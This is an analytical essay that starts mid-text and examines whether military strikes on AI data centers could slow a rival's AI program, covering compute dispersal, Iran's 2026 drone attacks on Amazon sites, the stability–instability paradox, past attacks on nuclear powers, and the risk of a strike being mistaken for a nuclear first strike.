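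| Number of sites | Sites to destroy to remove 80%, equal shares | Sites to destroy to remove 80%, largest fifth holds half | Sites to destroy to remove 50%, largest fifth holds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| 100 | 80 | 68 | 20 |

An attack on five sites might resemble the Israeli and American strikes on nuclear programs, while an attack on a hundred would be a national bombing campaign. An uneven distribution of compute across sites helps the attacker much more if the goal is to remove half of it than if the goal is to remove 80 percent, which requires hitting most of the smaller sites as well as the large ones. People who say that a few targets would suffice may be assuming a modest goal or a country with few sites.

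The 80 percent figure is arbitrary, and destroying that much compute may not stop a determined state. Stanford HAI put world AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. If 72 percent of that is in the United States, the surviving fifth of American compute would equal about 2.5 million H100s, more than the largest single site has now. China's total through 2025 was perhaps 2 million, judging by Epoch's estimate of smuggled chips, so a fifth would be about 400,000. The largest AI supercomputer had 200,000 chips in March 2025.

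Attacking only the data centers that frontier developers use would require hitting fewer targets, but it would leave more compute intact. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users, and a government could take it over and give it to the developers. New chips would further limit the effect of a strike. Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months. A country that kept adding chips at that pace, and had buildings ready for them, would make up a loss of 80 percent in about eight months. China would probably take longer, since it has trouble buying the best chips.

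### Training across several sites

After a strike, much of the surviving compute would be scattered among smaller sites, so it matters whether a developer can combine them for one training run. Developers prefer to keep a run's chips on one campus with very fast connections because the chips constantly exchange results. They can also divide a run among campuses, either by using high-capacity fiber links or by letting each site work longer before it shares its results. The second method needs less communication but can make training less efficient.

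Google wrote in its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models that it had trained the largest one across several data centers. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by Introl, which sells data center services, repeats a Chinese claim that a network linking 40 cities, opened in December 2025, reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. The claim is unverified, and even if it holds for some computing tasks, it does not mean that anyone has trained a frontier model across such a network.

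Dividing a training run among several sites makes it easier to interrupt but harder to prevent. If all the sites have to work together, losing one will stop the run for a while. But developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, and they can resume from the latest copy on whatever chips are left. To prevent the run, an attacker would have to destroy so much compute that the rest could not finish in a useful time. If a run would take three months on all of a country's compute, it would take fifteen on a fifth of it, assuming that the scattered chips worked as efficiently as before. That delay might be long enough for an attacker who expected a treaty within the year, but it would not be enough for one who wanted to hold back a rival indefinitely.

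An attacker may also be unsure which site a training run is using. Epoch notes that a data center can run many jobs for different customers at once, and that contracts between AI developers and the cloud companies that rent them chips are often secret. The attacker could hit every plausible site, which would make the strike larger, or hit only a few and risk bombing a building that mostly served banks and hospitals. Barnett and Scher warn that training may become harder to see. A run spread over many ordinary-looking centers, for example, would be harder to find than one on a single huge campus.

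### Underground and hardened data centers

There is no good public evidence that any country has put a frontier AI data center underground. The largest known sites are ordinary buildings above ground, and Epoch can estimate their size because much of their equipment is visible from space. Companies have kept smaller data centers in old mines and bunkers for years, and Tencent, a Chinese internet company, has built one in tunnels dug into a hill. Frontier training sites are harder to bury because they produce so much heat, as the AI Frontiers essay points out. Epoch says some data centers have no obvious outside cooling, so a well-hidden site is possible, but it expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power.

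Discussion of moving AI data centers underground is mostly about future facilities. After Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf, an analyst quoted by The Next Web said that new facilities would need physical hardening, might have to go underground, or might have to be built in another country. The analyst was making a suggestion to owners and did not report that anyone was building such a site.

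For now, American and Chinese data centers are protected mainly by being inside a nuclear power's borders. If their owners hardened them, an attacker would need a heavier strike, or more than one, for each site. Hardening could also be dangerous while under way, since a rival that saw a protected site being built might conclude that it had to act before the site was finished. Israel reasoned similarly when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before the reactor was running.

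### Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers

American companies also have data centers abroad, which could be attacked without striking American territory, but this would do little to stop American AI. Even if American companies owned every AI chip outside the United States and China, their foreign sites would hold only about a fifth of their compute.

Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, after the United States and Israel had begun bombing it at the end of February. Amazon said that "objects" hit one of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, causing "sparks and fire". About 60 cloud services failed, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Amazon later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a site in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's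 *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes the company's account of structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

To protect against accidents, Amazon divides each of its regions into separate groups of data centers, called availability zones, so that customers can switch to another zone if one fails. The attacks disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Customers who used one damaged zone as the backup for another lost both. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that the outages affected banks and payment systems.

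Recovery was slow, partly because the attacks continued. Drones hit the Bahrain site again a few weeks later, and the last reported strike on Amazon's sites came in early April. After that, both regions were partly working and some zones were completely down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Amazon expected repairs to take several months, stopped billing customers there and urged them to move to other regions. An attack around the same time damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai.

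Iran made clear that it saw these companies as part of the American war effort. According to Simanjuntak, in *Iran Is Hitting Data Centers*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned on 31 March that 18 American companies operating in the Gulf were legitimate targets because they were suspected of supporting American intelligence. The Guards also published satellite footage of a campus planned for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi. According to Ma (2026), in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, David Deptula, a retired American general who heads an air power institute, thinks the attacks prove that data centers are an extension of national power. The attacks show at least that Iran saw data centers this way. Kahn wrote on 9 March that the effect on American forces was unknown, so TechRadar's later statement that the attack knocked some military capabilities offline needs caution.

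The case is good evidence that a fairly small attack can put a commercial data center out of use for months without destroying it, and can harm customers who have nothing to do with the war. It also suggests that attacks on a few sites do not easily change a country's plans. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran wanted to create doubt about the Emirates' AI projects and failed. The Emirati AI company G42 said that its conviction had "only deepened", though a company seeking investors would say so regardless. Epoch AI's *War in Iran and AI* is more cautious about projects in the Gulf, but predicts little effect on global compute growth unless the war escalates dramatically.

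The attack on Amazon's data centers is much weaker evidence about national AI programs. Amazon was selling general cloud services to customers in the region, and there is no sign that anyone was training a frontier model in the damaged buildings. Most of Amazon's compute was in the United States, out of Iran's reach. A similar attack on the largest American or Chinese training campuses could do much more to slow a frontier project.

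The case also doesn't show how a nuclear power would respond to an attack on data centers on its own soil. The buildings were in the Emirates and Bahrain, and the United States was already at war with Iran, so we can't know how it would have responded to an attack on the data centers alone.

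## The stability–instability paradox: does nuclear deterrence make a limited strike safer?

Someone who wants to bomb a data center in China or the United States can argue that the target country would not retaliate with nuclear weapons, because it would then suffer a nuclear strike itself, and no government would accept that over a few buildings. This argument is an application of the stability–instability paradox, the claim that secure nuclear deterrence makes smaller wars and attacks more likely. An essay from the Modern War Institute lists the paradox among the Cold War ideas that remain useful for thinking about advanced AI, if people apply them with discernment.

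### The argument and its doubters

The usual source is a 1965 essay by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. He was writing about Europe, where Western governments believed that the Soviet bloc had the stronger armies and relied on American nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, explains why this threat became harder to believe as the Soviet arsenal grew: carrying it out would have been suicidal for the United States. Snyder wrote that if neither side could disarm the other, both would be "less inhibited about initiating conventional war". Robert Jervis stated the idea more generally in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). As an argument, it has four steps:

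1. Two states each have a second-strike capability, and both know it.
2. Neither can gain from starting a nuclear war.
3. Answering a limited conventional attack with nuclear weapons would start such a war, so neither will do it.
4. A state that expects to do well in a limited fight can therefore attack without much fear of nuclear retaliation.

Snyder and Jervis were both less sure of the paradox than people who cite them tend to be. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, notes in *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) that Snyder's essay added that "one could argue precisely the opposite". Jervis came to doubt that an attacker could count on keeping events under control, as Bailo and Goldsmith point out in *No paradox here* (2021). The Soviet invasion that worried NATO never came, and scholars still disagree about whether Moscow ever wanted one.

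Even if the argument is right that secure arsenals make limited attacks more common, each attack could still lead to nuclear use. If secure arsenals halved the chance of any one attack ending in nuclear use but tripled the number of attacks, the total risk of nuclear use would rise by about half.

### The risk of losing control

The third step assumes that nuclear war begins only when a leader decides to begin it. Thomas Schelling thought the main danger was that war could become nuclear without such a decision. A conventional war can turn nuclear through a false alarm, a commander who exceeds orders, or an attack that accidentally damages nuclear command systems. On this view, both sides share a risk that neither fully controls, and fear of that risk deters limited attacks as well as large ones. Kurita describes a school of Western strategists who thought that even a slight chance of all-out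 war would keep the Soviet Union out of Western Europe.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, turned this view into a mathematical model in which the length of the conflict matters most. If fighting slips into nuclear war at a rate *n* and ends by conventional means at a rate *c*, the chance that it ends in nuclear war is *n*/(*n* + *c*). Evenly matched opponents fight for longer, so *c* is lower and the nuclear risk is higher. If *n* is one in a thousand per day, a conflict that would otherwise last two days on average has about a 0.2 percent chance of turning nuclear, and one that would last a hundred days has about a 9 percent chance.

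That seems to favor a quick raid on a data center over a long campaign, but Schram's model assumes the risk is the same at every moment of the fighting. He leaves for later research whether a large first strike or the need to decide quickly is especially dangerous. A surprise attack on a nuclear power's territory has both features. A one-night raid also starts a longer conflict if the target hits back.

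The risk of nuclear war also depends on the size of the attack. Bailo and Goldsmith draw on a model by the political scientist Robert Powell, in which a challenger that uses more force is more likely to win the conventional fight but also more likely to cause a nuclear war. Removing most of a country's compute would take a lot of force, because the attacker would have to hit so many sites.

### Pakistan and the weaker side

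Many scholars have used the paradox to explain why India and Pakistan kept fighting in Kashmir after both had nuclear weapons. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, argued that these scholars had the logic backwards. Pakistan is the weaker side and wants to change the border. If a conventional war were unlikely to turn nuclear, India could answer a Pakistani incursion with its full strength, which would give Pakistan good reason not to try one. Kapur thinks Pakistan can risk small attacks because a full-scale war might well turn nuclear, which makes India reluctant to start one.

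Snyder's version helps the stronger conventional power, while Kapur's helps the weaker one. An American strike on Chinese data centers is closer to Snyder's case, although the American advantage near China's coast is smaller than it used to be. Kapur's account suits Russia better, since Russia is behind in AI, weaker than NATO in conventional forces, and might expect fear of nuclear war to limit the response if it sabotaged a rival's data center. Kurita notes that a weaker challenger is safer using proxies, paramilitary forces and small probes than launching an open conventional attack. This gives some support to the covert early steps of MAIM and much less to the bombing.

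### Retaliation in kind

Whichever version is right, the target can still reply with conventional weapons. Kurita argues that a proportionate reply is especially hard to deter, because the side that struck first does not want a nuclear war either. If Washington could destroy a Chinese data center because Beijing would not use nuclear weapons over it, Beijing could destroy an American air base or data center for the same reason. For now, American bases and ships in Asia are the easiest targets for China to reach.

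Washington would then have to choose between accepting the loss and striking again. Even if each reply were proportionate to the last, the two countries could end up in a large war. The target might also decide not to hit back. In Schram's model, nuclear risk makes fighting worse for the defender too, and a defender with weak conventional forces may give way. But an attacker would be unwise to rely on that after bombing the defender's own territory.

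Over time, states that fear limited attacks may try to make their nuclear threats more believable. Kapur writes that the United States put troops and short-range nuclear weapons in Western Europe partly so that any Soviet invasion would involve American nuclear forces. A government that expected raids on its data centers could announce that it might respond with nuclear weapons, which would make later crises more dangerous, including those unrelated to AI.

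### Whether a strike on a homeland is limited

Snyder's problem arose over the territory of allies. In Kapur's account of the Cold War, the United States might have used nuclear weapons to defend its own homeland but was unlikely to do so for France or Germany. That difference made a limited war in Europe seem possible, but it disappears when the target is in China or the United States. Krepon thinks that nuclear rivals can get through very rough periods, especially if they tacitly agree not to play with fire in each other's back yards. A strike on a data center deep inside a rival's territory would break that rule about as clearly as a conventional attack can.

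Kapur uses a different test, counting fighting between regular armies as limited if it does not cross international borders on a scale that threatens the loser with catastrophic defeat. One raid on a data center would be limited by this test, and perhaps thirty would be too, because the target would still have its army and its government. But a state would attack because it believed, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, that a rival with the only superintelligence could dominate everyone else. If the target's leaders believed this too, they could see losing most of their compute as a catastrophic defeat, and would be unlikely to consider the attack limited.

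The first step of the paradox, which requires both arsenals to be secure, raises a similar difficulty. A state that attacked because it thought a rival's AI was about to expose its nuclear forces would no longer regard the nuclear balance as stable. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager 2015, unpublished draft) uses a simple model of this situation. If one side could gain by launching first, the other has a reason to launch before it loses its weapons, so both expect any conventional war to become nuclear. Governments that foresee this avoid conventional war. A government that attacked anyway, because it thought time was running out, would do so when the paradox offered it the least protection against nuclear escalation.

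### Five attacks on nuclear-armed states

Few states have attacked a nuclear power. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* lists four cases: the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, the Falklands War of 1982 and the Kargil conflict of 1999. The list omits Iraq, which fired about forty Scud missiles at Israel in 1991, and the fighting of 2025 has made it out of date.

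On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty of them. Mao Zedong seems to have wanted to warn Moscow off after its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. Soviet forces counterattacked with armor and rockets two weeks later, and in August they destroyed a Chinese unit on the Xinjiang border, far to the west. Soviet officials also hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites, and a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to one. China had few deliverable nuclear weapons. In October it moved its leaders out of Beijing, put its forces on alert and began border talks.

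The Chinese attack was limited to the border, and Michael Gerson's 2010 study for the research organization CNA found that Mao had not expected Moscow to respond with nuclear threats. The crisis is also a precedent for MAIM because Moscow considered a preventive strike on a nuclear-armed rival's most valued technology. Moscow held back, and historians disagree about whether the main reason was China's small arsenal, American disapproval or the prospect of a long land war.

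Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had occupied since 1967, on 6 October 1973. Many governments already suspected that Israel had nuclear weapons. Egypt wanted a strip of land across the Suez Canal and a return to diplomacy, and its troops advanced only about ten kilometers at first. Syria wanted the Golan back. Israel counterattacked with conventional forces and ended the war about 100 kilometers from Cairo and 40 from Damascus. The war is weak evidence about attacks on a homeland, because almost all the ground fighting took place outside Israel's pre-1967 borders. Even so, Defense Minister Moshe Dayan proposed on the second day to prepare a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, according to a government adviser whom the historian Avner Cohen interviewed.

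In early 1999, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied peaks near Kargil, up to about ten kilometers inside Indian-held territory. They wanted to threaten an Indian supply road and draw attention to the dispute over Kashmir. India retook most of the peaks with infantry, artillery and aircraft, in fighting that killed more than a thousand people. During the conflict, Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal to defend its territory.

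During the Kargil conflict, India's cabinet forbade its forces to cross the Line of Control, even when early operations were failing. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, considers nuclear deterrence the best explanation for the lack of full-scale war, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conditional restraint* argues that Kargil was not a case of nuclear deterrence at all. India's army chief at the time said political leaders wanted international support. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can settle the matter.

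India went much further in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-held Kashmir, India struck nine sites on 7 May that it linked to militants, including one about 100 kilometers inside Pakistan's Punjab province. Pakistan shot at the Indian aircraft, and India later admitted losing some. Both sides then launched drone attacks. On 10 May, India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Pakistan fired at Indian bases. Pakistani officials said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the nuclear arsenal, but the defense minister then denied it. A ceasefire began the same day.

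The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is the best case for the paradox, because India bombed Pakistan's heartland and neither country used nuclear weapons. India also said it had avoided Pakistani military sites on the first night, which made it easier for Pakistan to decide how to respond. Within three days, though, the targets had changed from militants' buildings to major air bases, and a state-backed AI data center has more in common with an air base than with a militant group's building.

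Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but it has made the deepest attacks on a nuclear power. Its drones have hit Russian refineries, air bases and even early-warning radars. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks smuggled near Russian bomber bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. It aimed to destroy aircraft that were firing missiles at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and half of those destroyed. Some of these bombers can carry nuclear weapons. Russia replied with large missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities. Some Russian commentators called for a nuclear response, but the Kremlin did not publicly threaten one. Russia had sent a stronger signal in November 2024. After Ukraine fired American and British missiles into Russia, Russia fired a new nuclear-capable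 missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro.

The Ukrainian raid shows that a nuclear power can absorb a damaging strike thousands of kilometers inside its territory, even on part of its nuclear forces, without using nuclear weapons. Russia's restraint is more impressive because it did not have to fear a nuclear reply from Ukraine. But Russia was already at war with Ukraine and bombing it most nights, so it had an obvious way to respond. It also had no reason to think that Ukrainian nuclear missiles would follow the drones. If China or the United States bombed the other's data centers in peacetime, the leader of the attacked country would have neither advantage.

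None of the five was a deliberate attack by the United States, Russia or China on the interior of one of the other two. The nearest event was in October 1950, when two American jets strafed a Soviet airfield near Vladivostok after a navigation error. Washington admitted the mistake and offered to pay for the damage. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* notes that the United States has no direct territorial dispute with Russia or China and is far from both. India and Pakistan can confine a fight to Kashmir, and each can see when the other has crossed the Line of Control. A conflict over data centers would have no such boundary.

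### What the statistics show

Several researchers have looked for the paradox in data on pairs of states. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs across the international system, measuring minor disputes separately from wars. When both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war were much lower, but they took more risks in smaller disputes. He concluded that this supported the paradox.

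Earlier work implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war with each other. According to LSE (2013), Bell and Miller traced this inflated estimate to a computational error. Very large estimates are a known hazard in this kind of work because the usual regression has no finite answer for a group with no wars in the data. Using different methods and accounting for whether a pair had fought before, Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and not significantly more or less likely to have minor conflicts. Pairs with only one nuclear state did have more minor conflict, but Suh (2022), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, found that this result was not robust and that nuclear states were less likely to be the targets of military disputes.

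Snyder wrote about stable nuclear balances, and two states can both have nuclear weapons without having a stable balance. Kroenig and Trager tried to measure stability directly, using only pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992. They called a pair stable if each state could deliver a nuclear weapon to the other's homeland. Moving from an unstable to a stable balance was associated with a 950 percent increase in the probability of a military dispute, to more than ten times the original level. This is the strongest statistical support for the paradox, but it comes from a draft and rests on only 46 disputes, a count that includes threats and shows of force.

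Bailo and Goldsmith object to comparing nuclear rivals with every other pair of states. In their data, covering 1954 to 2010, only 1,115 of 566,221 yearly observations involve two nuclear states, and many of the others are pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey that would have little to fight about with or without nuclear weapons. The nuclear pairs also include allies such as France and Britain. Bailo and Goldsmith instead compared each of three rivalries with a weighted mix of other pairs of states, whose record of conflict had been similar to the rivals' own before the second rival acquired nuclear weapons. After that point, India and Pakistan fought more than the comparison predicted. China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States, although the data for North Korea covered only a few years.

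The paradox may operate in some rivalries, but nobody has shown that it is a general rule. Studies of the paradox also provide almost no evidence about air raids on a homeland, because such raids have been rare. A border skirmish and a naval show of force can count equally as disputes.

### The attacks that leaders avoided

Leaders tend to avoid attacks they think will escalate. Suppose governments consider a hundred attacks on nuclear powers, of which eighty have a 1 percent chance of causing nuclear use and twenty have a 30 percent chance. If leaders can tell them apart and carry out only the safer eighty, a historian will see a risk of 1 percent, although the average for all hundred is nearly 7 percent and the risk for the rejected attacks is 30 percent.

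Some evidence suggests that leaders hold back against nuclear-armed opponents. In *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied international crises from 1945 to 2000 and, after adjusting for two kinds of selection, found that the opponents of nuclear states showed restraint in using violence. Nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. In 1969, the Soviet Union considered bombing China's nuclear program but did not, so the attack that would be most relevant to judging a strike on data centers never took place.

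The five conflicts are also too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each had had a 10 percent chance of ending in nuclear use, there would still have been about a 59 percent chance that none of them did.

Selection could also help an attacker. A government that judged the risks as well as past governments seem to have done might find a data center it could strike as safely as the targets attacked in 2025. But Yudkowsky and Soares want states to destroy an unmonitored data center even if its owner threatens nuclear retaliation. A government that had promised this could not call off attacks that looked too dangerous, so its strikes would include the kind that past leaders avoided.

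## How a strike on data centers could be mistaken for an attack on nuclear forces or leaders

The stability–instability paradox depends on the target being able to tell a limited strike from the start of a nuclear war. A government under attack has to work this out quickly from radar tracks, satellite warnings and damage reports, some of which may be wrong. It would most fear a counterforce strike, which aims to destroy its nuclear weapons before it can use them, and a decapitation strike, which aims to kill its leaders or cut their control over its forces. If it believed either was under way, it would have a reason to use its nuclear weapons while it still could, even if the attacker only wanted to destroy chips.

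### Inadvertent escalation and entanglement

The political scientist Barry Posen gave this problem its usual name in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). Inadvertent escalation happens when an attacker does what it planned to do but doesn't expect the opponent to find the act escalatory. Posen studied plans for a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union. NATO aircraft would have bombed Soviet radars and air defenses, and the US Navy planned to hunt Soviet submarines in northern waters, including those that carried nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union could have lost part of its nuclear deterrent before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, and its leaders might have escalated before they lost more.

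Caitlin Talmadge argued in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) that an American campaign against China's conventional forces would also threaten parts of its nuclear arsenal, and that wartime suspicion would lead Chinese leaders to expect worse. Limited nuclear use might then seem their least bad option, despite China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

*Escalation through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) focuses on the satellites, radars and communications networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. This is a form of entanglement, the sharing of sites, networks or weapons between nuclear and non-nuclear missions. The best-known danger is that a state uses its nuclear weapons because it fears losing them. *Escalation through Entanglement* adds two others. In "misinterpreted warning", the target believes that an attack on its sensors, made for ordinary military reasons, is preparation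 for a nuclear strike. In the "damage-limitation window", the target fears it will soon lose the systems it would need to reduce the harm from a nuclear war, and acts before they are gone.

In *Entanglement*, the Russian specialists Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov think politicians and military experts in Russia and elsewhere underestimate these risks because they believe escalation would be deliberate. An official with that belief would also be inclined to think an attacker who damaged a warning radar did so deliberately.

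Most of this literature is about wars already under way. A single raid on data centers would do far less damage to nuclear forces than the campaigns Posen and Talmadge describe. But if the raid came in peacetime, the country attacked would have no earlier fighting to help it interpret the first missiles.

A RAND study for the US Air Force gives some support to the view that a careful attacker could manage the risk. In *Keeping a U.S.-China Conflict over Taiwan Under the Nuclear Threshold*, Geist, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2024) describe seventeen pathways to Chinese nuclear first use and conclude that the choice of targets is the most influential factor under American control. By that standard, data centers are a better choice than missile bases. But the attacker still has to reach them, and the attacked state has to recognize them as data centers.

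### Missiles that can carry either kind of warhead

A radar can track an incoming missile but can't show whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional. Several missiles and aircraft in all three countries can deliver either kind, including China's DF-26 missile, which can fly about 4,000 kilometers, and the American B-2 bomber.

The ambiguity would be worst in a Chinese missile attack on the United States. Delaney points out that China's longest-range missiles, the DF-5B and DF-41, do not seem to give it a way to strike that Washington would recognize as non-nuclear. Both are nuclear missiles, so American officers who saw one coming would assume it carried a nuclear warhead and would have about half an hour before it landed. Delaney thinks this could make China especially reluctant to attack this way. The same ambiguity is the main problem with Hu Xijin's suggestion of putting a conventional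 warhead on an intercontinental missile. The Pentagon reported in 2023 that China might be exploring conventionally armed missiles of that range.

In 2006, the Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on some of the Trident missiles carried by US submarines, so that the United States could hit a distant target within an hour. Vladimir Putin warned that year that launching such a missile could provoke a full-scale nuclear response. Congress declined to fund the plan, largely because Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack.

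A state under attack can infer something about the attacker's aim from the number of missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more. By the same reasoning, a few missiles aimed at one data center would not look much like a disarming attack, but an attack on dozens of sites might.

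### Air defenses and command networks on the way in

Destroying the air defenses on the way to a data center would also leave nuclear forces more exposed. Acton (2019) explains in *For Better or for Worse* that attacks on command systems serving both nuclear and conventional forces would weaken the target's control over its nuclear weapons, even during a conventional war. China's Rocket Force, a branch of its military, operates both nuclear and conventional land-based missiles. An attacker trying to prevent a conventional counterattack would be tempted to cut the Rocket Force's communications, and Chinese leaders could easily conclude that the attacker was targeting the nuclear missiles.

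An attacker could leave the radars and networks alone and accept that it might lose more aircraft. Geist and colleagues expect such trade-offs between military usefulness, the survival of the attacking force and control of escalation. They want the US Air Force to have enough bombers to let a president prioritize controlling escalation. That is sensible advice, but following it would mean sending crews on a more dangerous mission to reassure the target country.

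### Data centers that also serve the military

A country may see its data center as part of its armed forces while the attacker sees it as an AI project. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models "at all classification levels", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists recent partnerships between the Pentagon and SpaceXAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. China also has a policy of using civilian technology for military purposes.

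There is no public evidence that any country runs its nuclear command system on the compute it uses to train frontier models, and American cloud companies keep classified work in separate facilities. But a data center could support nuclear forces in other ways, for example by helping analysts interpret satellite images or find an opponent's missile launchers. A strike that interrupted this work would leave the target country less able to understand the attack while it was happening. The attacker probably would not know which buildings did this work, because the owner would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

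Supporters of MAIM already want data centers far from cities, and Delaney suggests keeping the centers away from critical military infrastructure too. This would help only if rivals believed the separation was real, which would require inspection or considerable openness.

### Cyberattacks and blinded sensors

Espionage and cyberattack, the early steps of MAIM, seem less dangerous than bombing, but the target state could still misread them if they reach military networks. Acton warns in *Escalation through Entanglement* that states may misinterpret cyber espionage against military command systems. An intruder who can copy data from a system can often damage it too, so a state that discovers the intrusion can't be sure of its purpose. If the attacker later used a cyberattack to blind air-defense radars before a raid, the target state would have to decide whether the attacker had also tampered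 with the systems that warn of nuclear attack.

Ukrainian attacks have tested Russia's tolerance for damage to its missile-warning radars. In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones reportedly hit a station near Armavir in southern Russia that detects incoming ballistic missiles. Satellite images showed damage to one of its buildings. Within days, another drone reportedly attacked a similar station near Orsk, more than 1,500 kilometers from Ukrainian-held territory. A Ukrainian official said the radars were monitoring Ukrainian military activity. An American official told the *Washington Post* that the radars had not been supporting the war and that Russia might think the strikes were targeting its nuclear deterrent.

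Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine damaged an early-warning radar, although its nuclear principles at the time, like the present ones, allowed nuclear use after attacks on sites its nuclear forces needed in order to respond. This is good evidence that such damage doesn't lead automatically to nuclear war. It is much weaker evidence about how Russia would react to an American strike, because Moscow had no nuclear attack from Ukraine to fear. If American missiles had done the same damage on their way to a data center, Moscow could have mistaken it for preparation for a nuclear attack.

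### Capital regions

Some data centers are close to national leaders. Northern Virginia, across the river from Washington, has more data center capacity than any other region in the world, though most of it is used for ordinary cloud computing and the largest training campuses are elsewhere. Many Chinese AI companies are based in Beijing, and most of Russia's commercial data center capacity is in or around Moscow.

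Missiles aimed at data centers near a capital could be mistaken for an attempt to kill the country's leaders, who would have to decide how to respond while in danger themselves. Soviet leaders feared such an attack in the early 1980s, when they thought American missiles in West Germany could hit Moscow within about ten minutes. They built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed them. Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025 could add to this fear, because Israel killed Iran's most senior commanders on the same night that it began bombing the country's nuclear sites.

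An attacker could remove much of this danger by sparing every data center close to the capital. But that would leave the compute there intact, and the target would learn to build its next data center near the capital too.

### An attacker that is close to AGI

Leaders judge an attack partly by what they already think of the attacker, and many would be especially suspicious of a rival that seemed about to build AGI. Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. This is one researcher's guess, but it suggests that Beijing could readily take a strike on its data centers as a step toward disarming China.

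Washington could promise not to use its advantage that way, but Delaney doubts this would reassure Beijing much, because little would stop the United States from breaking the promise once it had the advantage. A halt to American AI projects would reassure Beijing more, partly because Beijing could check some of the halt itself.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, shows how these suspicions could combine. The numbers below are illustrative, and no one has measured them.

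Suppose Chinese leaders in a crisis think there is a 2 percent chance that the United States will try to disarm them. They then detect missiles, failing radars and an intrusion into a military network. Suppose these signs would appear together in 80 percent of crises with a disarming attack and 5 percent of crises without one. In a thousand such crises, 20 would involve a disarming attack, and 16 of those would produce the signs. The other 980 would produce them 49 times. So 16 of the 65 crises with these signs, or about 25 percent, would involve a disarming attack.

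Now suppose Washington has announced a limited strike on data centers and Chinese leaders believe the announcement. They would expect to see missiles and failing radars in a limited strike, so the 5 percent rises to, say, 50 percent. The pattern then appears in 490 of the 980 harmless cases, and the chance that the attack is a disarming one falls to 16 in 506, or about 3 percent.

| Situation | Chance of a disarming attack beforehand | Chance of the pattern if it is one | Chance of the pattern if it is not | Chance of a disarming attack after seeing the pattern |
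|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 2% | 80% | 5% | 25% |
| Notice, half believed | 2% | 80% | 20% | 8% |
| Notice, believed | 2% | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| Attacker close to AGI, no notice | 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Attacker close to AGI, notice believed | 10% | 80% | 50% | 15% |

The leaders' initial suspicion matters as much as the notice. If they start at 10 percent because they think the United States is about to build AGI, the same pattern raises their suspicion to 64 percent, and even with credible notice it is 15 percent.

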